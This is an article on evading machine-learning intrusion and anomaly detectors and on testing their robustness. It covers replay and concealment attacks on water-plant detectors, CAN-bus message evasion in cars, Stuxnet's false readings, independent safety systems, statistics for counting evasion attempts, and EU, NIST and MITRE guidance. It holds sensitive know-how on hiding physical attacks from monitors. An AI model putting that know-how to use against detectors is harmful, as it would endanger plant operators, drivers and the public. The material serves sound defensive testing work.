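| WADI (68% before) | All 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| | 30 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
| | 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| | Those of one controller | 64% | 12% | 36% |

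Replay worked very well when the attacker controlled every signal. When the attacker controlled only some, it often made detection more likely, because the old readings did not fit the current ones. For example, if a replayed reading shows a pump switched off while an untouched sensor shows water flowing from it, the mismatch can trigger an alarm. Replaying four signals in WADI still lowered detection to 44%.

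The drop from 68% to 12% with only 4 of 82 signals assumes a lucky attacker, because the researchers chose the four signals separately for each attack, after seeing which ones an unrestricted attacker changed most often. An attacker who controls only one controller's signals is more realistic, and the search did equally well in that case. The third method also worked on BATADAL against two other kinds of neural network. When the attacker controlled all 43 signals, detection fell from 63% to 12% for one and from 67% to 18% for the other.

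Erba and colleagues then tested the methods live on the Singapore plant, with the attacker in control of all the readings. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the attacker did not conceal them, and none when the attacker did. The attacker's autoencoder altered a set of readings in about 5 milliseconds, well within the 10 seconds between new readings. The researchers add that adversarial training does not apply to such a detector, because it trains without attack examples.

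Later work has mostly used a small number of water plants. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have typically adapted public datasets to produce a limited number of stealthy attacks on specific detectors. In one study it describes, the attacker sent one false value to the controller and a different one to the detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites an experiment by Zizzo and colleagues in which hiding attacks on a water treatment plant required changing an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. Its own attack alters the arrival times of network observations and leaves the values unchanged, so checking that each reading is genuine would not by itself reveal that a reading was late.

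### Evasion inside a vehicle

The electronic units that control a car's engine, brakes and other functions exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. It has no encryption or authentication, so any device on it can read every message and impersonate another device. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested six anomaly detectors that examine message contents, using traffic recorded in real vehicles. Their attacker controls a device on the bus and uses gradient methods to adjust a series of false messages, rounding each value to fit the message format.

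The most effective method lowered the detection rate by an average of 31 percentage points when the attacker knew the model. The average drop was about 10 points when the attacker did not have the model, whether they had the detector's training data or only similar data. Some alterations made by attackers without the model raised the detection rate.

Evading the detector often made the attack ineffective. Suppose an attacker wants a car travelling at 80 km/h to report a speed of zero. The search moves the false value towards what the detector expects, and the message may not pass until the value reaches 78, which is too close to the true speed to achieve anything. Longari and colleagues found that the altered signal was almost identical to the genuine one in several cases. They judged the effect by comparing graphs of the signals and had no test vehicle, so they could not measure how a car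 would respond.

The attacker also has very little time to compute each message. In one dataset, sequences prepared in advance worked reliably for two of the twelve kinds of message. For the other ten, they worked only in the rare cases where the preceding traffic was almost identical to the traffic used to prepare the attack.

False alarms were a problem even without evasion. On the same dataset, for every type of attack except random values, over 60% of the alarms from four of the detectors were false. Longari and colleagues warn that adversarial training could cause more false alarms and make a detector unusable in a car.

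### False readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the documented case of an attack designed to show false readings to operators. The readings were also meant to deceive conventional alarm software and the plant's control program, but Stuxnet did not evade a learned detector.

Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that are sensitive to gas pressure. According to Langner, an early version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. This resembles the replay attack in which the attacker controls every signal. A detector that only checked whether the readings were consistent with each other might have accepted them. But real readings would not repeat exactly every 21 seconds, so a simple check for repetition could have exposed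 the attack.

Langner found that the later and better-known version, which changed the centrifuges' speed, did not use the recording, although many accounts say it did. That version suspended the normal control program, so the controller's memory kept the last normal speeds, and any screen that read from that memory would have shown nothing unusual.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem affecting at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year in normal use.

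### Physical limits and independent safety systems

Physical processes take time, which is an argument for worrying less about evasion. Suppose the tank in the first example has 300 mm of room above its normal maximum. An attacker needs 150 minutes to hide a rise of that size under the single-residual test and nearly ten hours under CUSUM. An operator who reads a gauge on the tank every eight hours would catch the second attack before the tank overflowed, but could miss the first. The detector is useful here even though it never raises an alarm, because it gives the operator time to check the level another way.

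*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* reports that manual intervention has so far prevented contamination, although attackers can already disrupt plants' internal operations. Intervention is less likely to stop attacks that conceal themselves, because operators who see normal readings have no reason to act. There is also little time to respond when the pH can reach a damaging level in under three minutes, or when a car is approaching a junction.

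A separate safety system can act without waiting for a person. A float switch wired directly to the tank's inlet valve would close the valve when the liquid reached a fixed height, whatever level the sensor reported. This is a strong defence against false readings if the attacker cannot also reach the switch.

The plant at Natanz depended on a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and released excess pressure. Stuxnet's early version took over the controllers that ran this system, and Langner believes it also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut. The later version left the protection system alone, but that system could only isolate centrifuges that were already failing. Langner thinks the early version's pressure attack was intended to wear the centrifuges out gradually. A safety system that acts only at a dangerous limit may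 never respond to such gradual damage.

Letting a detector trigger an automatic safety response creates another risk, because a false alarm then changes the process. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which an alarm made the controller switch from sensor readings to predictions. The designers had to ensure that a false alarm would never drive the process into an unsafe state.

If an attacker controls every sensor and actuator that a detector relies on, the residual can stay near zero while the process moves into a dangerous state. The defender then needs evidence from outside the system. At Natanz, the later attack slowed centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then sped them up again. Langner suggests that experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

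## How to test a detector's robustness

A robustness test has to measure how well a detector catches attacks chosen to evade it. Accuracy on recorded data is an average over attacks that were chosen without that detector in mind. For example, a classifier that catches 99 of 100 recorded variants of a botnet has a detection rate of 99% on those recordings. If an attacker discovers which variant it misses and sends only that one, the detection rate drops to zero.

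### What a good score on recordings can hide

Scores on recorded data tend to be too high even when no one is trying to evade the detector. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) identified ten pitfalls that lead researchers to overestimate their systems, and found them prevalent in security research (*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*). One is data snooping, in which information from the test data influences the model. Another is relying on spurious features, which predict the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to attacks.

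*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) gives an example of a spurious feature. The sender's operating system sets the initial limit on how many routers a packet may cross, commonly 64 for Linux and 128 for Windows. In one public dataset, harmless and malicious traffic came from different machines, so a model could score well by using this limit to recognise the machine.

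Even with the router limit removed, the XGBoost tree model had an F1 score of 99.7% on the network it was trained on but only 4.9% on a second network. After Atif and Ali removed seven more suspicious features, its score on the second network rose to 81.2%, while its score on the first stayed at 99.7%. Testing on the first network alone would not have shown the difference between the two versions.

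They also compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that read each flow as a line of text. In the evasion test, they moved the features of malicious flows halfway towards those of the average harmless flow.

| Test | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, F1 | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Second network, F1 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Second network, harmless flows flagged | 27.5% | 77.6% |
| Altered attacks on the first network, F1 | 77.2% | 94.5% |

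XGBoost performed better than RoBERTa on an unfamiliar network but worse on altered attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates natural changes in a model's input from adversarial ones. Good results on one kind of change are weak evidence about the other. Atif and Ali disclose two flaws in their comparison of the two models. They trained RoBERTa only once per network, and they had also used about 13% of its test set on each network to choose which version of the model to keep, which is a mild case of data snooping.

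### Describing the attacker and setting the threshold

A robustness test should start with a written description of the attacker's goal, powers and budget. The goal might be to run ransomware on a laptop or to copy 10 gigabytes of data out of a network. The powers include what the attacker knows about the detector and what feedback they get. The budget limits queries, time, money and the size of any alteration.

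A tester can check whether an attacker who owns a copy of a product, but cannot read its model, can get a given program to run undetected within 500 attempts and two days. The claim that a product "resists evasion" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the attacker's access, goal or limits.

The attacker's goal also determines what counts as success. An attacker who wants to steal data succeeds by copying it before the alert arrives. If the detector guards a physical process, the tester should measure how much harm an attacker can do before an alarm, as Urbina and colleagues did.

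The tester then sets the threshold to give the false-positive rate that customers use. Suppose an altered program scores 0.7. A laboratory that tolerates a 1% false-positive rate might set the threshold at 0.6 and record a detection. A product that has to stay below 0.01% might need a threshold of 0.9, which would let the program run.

Checking a low false-positive rate takes many harmless files. If a tester sees no false alarms on 3,000 of them, the rate could still be about 0.1%. Checking the rate of one in 100,000 that Kaspersky used would take about 300,000 harmless files with no false alarms.

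The test set should also include unaltered harmless inputs. Atif and Ali note that a model that flags everything looks perfectly robust if the test contains only attacks. In their evasion test, RoBERTa flagged just 0.8% of harmless flows, so its high detection rate did not come from flagging everything. On the second network it caught 87% of attacks, but only by flagging most of the harmless traffic too.

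### Altering real objects and checking them

The tester alters real programs or sends real traffic, within the constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues set out for problem-space attacks. The tester must then run each altered sample that passes the detector to check that it still does its harm. For a network attack, this means checking the result at the target, such as whether a port scan still found the open ports.

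Suppose a detector catches 360 of 400 malicious programs. The tester makes one altered version of each of the 360, and 75 of these versions evade detection. Only 30 of the 75 still work.

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered files that pass, working or not | 75 of 360 (20.8%) |
| Altered files that pass and still work | 30 of 360 (8.3%) |
| All working malware that gets through, including the 40 programs missed at the start | 70 of 400 (17.5%) |

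The first figure overstates the attack's success because it includes broken files. The second is the best measure of the alterations' effect, and the third is the best measure of the customer's exposure. Publishing only the second would make a product look better than it is if it missed a lot of malware before anyone altered it.

The 45 broken files should also make the tester suspect the attack software. Song and colleagues found with Gym-malware that careless editing can ruin most of an attack's output. A better tool might turn some of those 45 files into successful attacks, so the tester should repair the software before attributing the low rate to the detector's robustness.

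### Letting the attacker react

Published attacks are a reasonable start, but the test also needs adaptive attacks. For these, the testers have to know how the defence works and have time to revise attacks that fail.

A tester should let even a simple attack vary the size of its changes, and count it as successful if any alteration within the budget evades the detector. In Atif and Ali's test, XGBoost's F1 fell to 62% when malicious flows moved 20% of the way towards the average harmless flow, but recovered to 82% when they moved 40%. An attacker who can move a flow 40% of the way can also stop at 20%, so a larger budget can never make the attacker worse off. Atif and Ali add that a stronger attacker would aim for a nearby harmless flow instead of the average one.

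The tester should repeat the attack on the complete product, installed as a customer would install it and connected to the vendor's servers, and record which layer stops each attempt. If one signature stops every altered file, the attacker may only need to change what that signature matches. The signatures in Ponte and colleagues' detector stopped far fewer attacks once the attacker knew them.

A detector needs retesting after every update to its model, its rules or the software that computes its features. Ordinary monthly updates partly undid the hardening of McFadden and colleagues' Android classifiers. Replaying old attacks shows whether an earlier fix still works. But the vendor may have trained the new model on those attacks, so the tester also has to search for new ones.

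### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to evade a detector and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

For any large number of attempts n without a success, the bound is roughly 3/n.

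A small chance per attempt can still be enough for a patient attacker. If each independent variant has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 variants passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The table combines the two calculations. The last column assumes that the true chance per attempt is as high as the bound allows.

| Attempts without a success | Upper 95% bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries |
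|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 2,920 | 0.1% | 5% |

If all 300 evasion attempts in a test fail, an attacker who makes 50 attempts could still have a nearly 40% chance of getting through at least once. Showing that this chance is below 5% takes almost ten times as many failed attempts, with no successes.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which is hard to achieve. If the 300 attempts are 30 variants of each of 10 programs, and all variants of a program pass or fail together, the tester has in effect made only 10 attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

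The same problem affects estimates of the attacker's chances. Suppose 2% of malicious programs evade the detector in every variant and the rest never do. An attacker with one program then has a 2% chance of success, however many variants they try. But an attacker who learns from each failure could have a better than 64% chance.

One setting in Atif and Ali's evasion test is an extreme case of dependence. Their attack replaces a malicious flow's adjustable features x with

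x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ,

where μ is the average harmless flow and ε is the strength of the attack. When ε is 1, the original flow drops out of the formula, and all 15,000 altered flows become the same point. XGBoost missed all of them and RoBERTa caught all of them, but each model had made only one decision, repeated 15,000 times. Treating RoBERTa's result as 15,000 independent trials would put the upper bound on evasion at 0.02%. With a single trial, the bound is 95%.

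Atif and Ali reported this and based no claim on that setting. At the lower strengths they relied on, only about 8,350 of the 15,000 flows were distinct, so the sample for those results is also smaller than it first appears.

### A benchmark that stayed in feature space

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared a random forest with two neural networks on 1.2 million flows from connected devices. They scaled each feature by its standard deviation, then used the gradient attacks FGSM and PGD to change each feature by up to ε. The table shows accuracy across harmless traffic and 11 types of attack traffic.

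| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |

Raj and colleagues call the random forest a "false champion" and recommend CNN-based models for networks that face evasion attacks. (CNN normally means a convolutional network, but theirs consists of six fully connected layers.) Their general warning is sound, because the most accurate model on recorded data was not the most robust one in the test, but their recommendation needs much stronger evidence than the benchmark provides.

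The attack changed feature lists and never produced traffic. The 30 features included the flow's identifier, the time it was recorded, and the ports and protocol, which a sender usually cannot change without breaking the intrusion. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples".

The recorded time may also have made the original task too easy. Experimenters often run each attack in its own block of time, and a random split puts flows from the same block in both the training and the test data. A model could learn when each attack took place, which would not help it detect attacks in later traffic. If the recording times had a standard deviation of one day, an ε of 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes, possibly into another block.

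The accuracy figures are also not detection rates, because the attack altered the harmless flows too, and mistaking one kind of scan for another counted as an error even though it would still raise an alert. The random forest's 26.8% is nearly what it would have scored by labelling every flow harmless, since harmless flows made up 26.9% of the test set. It may have missed almost every attack, but the overall accuracy is not enough to confirm this.

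Raj and colleagues also used different attacks on different models. They attacked the CNN and the LSTM using each model's own gradients. Gradient attacks do not work directly on a random forest, so they altered flows to fool the CNN and then sent those flows to the forest. The forest did very badly even against this indirect attack, and they did not try an attack designed for it.

### When a feature-space test gives a bound

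Raj and colleagues argue that their test gives an upper bound on vulnerability because an attacker with full knowledge is the strongest possible one. This reasoning is appealing because altering feature lists takes much less work than building working attacks, and Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does.

Suppose 25% of malicious flows could pass after some real alteration. If the tester's permitted feature changes include everything that real alterations can produce, at least 25% of flows must also have an evasive feature list, and the figure might be 30%. But the tester sees only what the search finds. If PGD finds evasive lists for 20% of flows, the measured rate is below the true risk:

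- real worst case (25%) ≤ feature-space worst case (30%)
- rate the search found (20%) ≤ feature-space worst case (30%)

Neither line makes the 20% an upper bound on the 25%. For the bound to hold, the permitted changes must cover everything a real attacker can do, including side effects, and the tester must find the worst case or prove a limit on it. The tested model must also match the deployed one, including its features and threshold.

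A tester can meet these conditions in a small problem by checking every combination of changes. The toy malware classifier had four harmless features that an attacker could add, which gives only 16 combinations. For a large model, a proof can meet the conditions, as with monotone detectors when the attacker can only add features. Standard gradient attacks provide neither an exhaustive check nor a proof, and limiting changes to 0.1 standard deviations per feature excludes an attacker who doubles a flow's duration.

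Atif and Ali's results are a lower bound on the detector's robustness to the attack they tested, although they describe the results as an upper bound. Their reason is that a real attacker might not be able to make some of the changes they tested. But if some of the successful changes are impossible in practice, the detector is more robust to this attack than the test suggests. The bound doesn't cover other attacks, and one aimed at nearby harmless flows might do better.

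Feature-space tests are still useful for screening. If a search finds a feature list that evades the detector, the tester can try to build a working attack that matches it. The tester learns much less from a search that finds nothing, unless the search covered every possibility.

### What guidance and regulation require

NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning, AI 100-2, gives defenders a common vocabulary, reviews defences and stresses the need to test them against strong adaptive attacks. It is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark for intrusion detectors or anti-virus products.

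MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE, lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems, such as evading a model. It also has case studies, including one on the Cylance bypass. Testers can use the catalogue to check for attacks they have overlooked, but it does not measure how well any product resists them.

The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. They must include, "where appropriate", measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article does not prescribe a test or an acceptable evasion rate. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

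These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for systems classed as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

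Even then, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not cover most of the detectors that researchers attack. Under Annex III, an AI system used in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to systems that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses. An ordinary NIDS or anti-virus product also appears to be excluded.

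The boundary is less clear for detectors that monitor physical processes. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in a power grid's operating data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns. A system that monitors the grid's communication network for intruders is not high-risk. A system that flags anomalies in operating data for a person to check is also not high-risk, if it only gives that person more information for their decisions. An operator might find it hard to tell this last kind of system from one that supports decisions about critical functions.

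Two systems in the same plant could therefore have different legal duties even though both would fail if they missed the same attack. The European Commission's draft narrows the category further by excluding components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which could rule out a process monitor built only to catch attackers. The draft also covers only operators that an EU country has officially identified as critical.

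The cybersecurity exclusion does not apply to the product laws in Annex I. According to the companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a cybersecurity component can count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. A false negative counts as a failure. A learned detector that blocks forged commands to an infusion pump might qualify if the pump also needs an independent conformity assessment.

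Both documents are drafts from May 2026, and the July regulation has since narrowed the definition of a safety component. The final guidelines may therefore draw the line elsewhere.

### What commercial anti-virus tests cover

In their routine tests, independent laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives expose complete anti-virus products to recent malware and count false alarms on harmless software. This avoids some of the problems with academic benchmarks, because the malware is real and all of the product's layers can respond. But the people who wrote the malware were not necessarily trying to evade the product under test.

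Some laboratories also test products against advanced threats. AV-Comparatives, for example, carries out targeted attacks using methods such as disguised code and malware that runs only in memory. These tests are closer to evasion, but they use a common set of attacks against every product rather than revising an attack each time a particular product blocks it.

Laboratories have good reason to use the same attacks on every product, because customers want to compare the results. An adaptive test would produce different attacks for each product, and its outcome would depend partly on the testers' skill and time. A laboratory could keep the comparison reasonably fair by giving testers the same budget for each product and reporting how much of it they needed.

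Scores from routine commercial tests are evidence of protection against current malware, but they do not measure resistance to adaptive evasion. Vendors can commission separate tests, as Cylance did after a bypass of its product became public. A customer reading such a test should check how many attempts the testers made, what the false-positive rate was, and whether the testers could revise their attacks after a failure.
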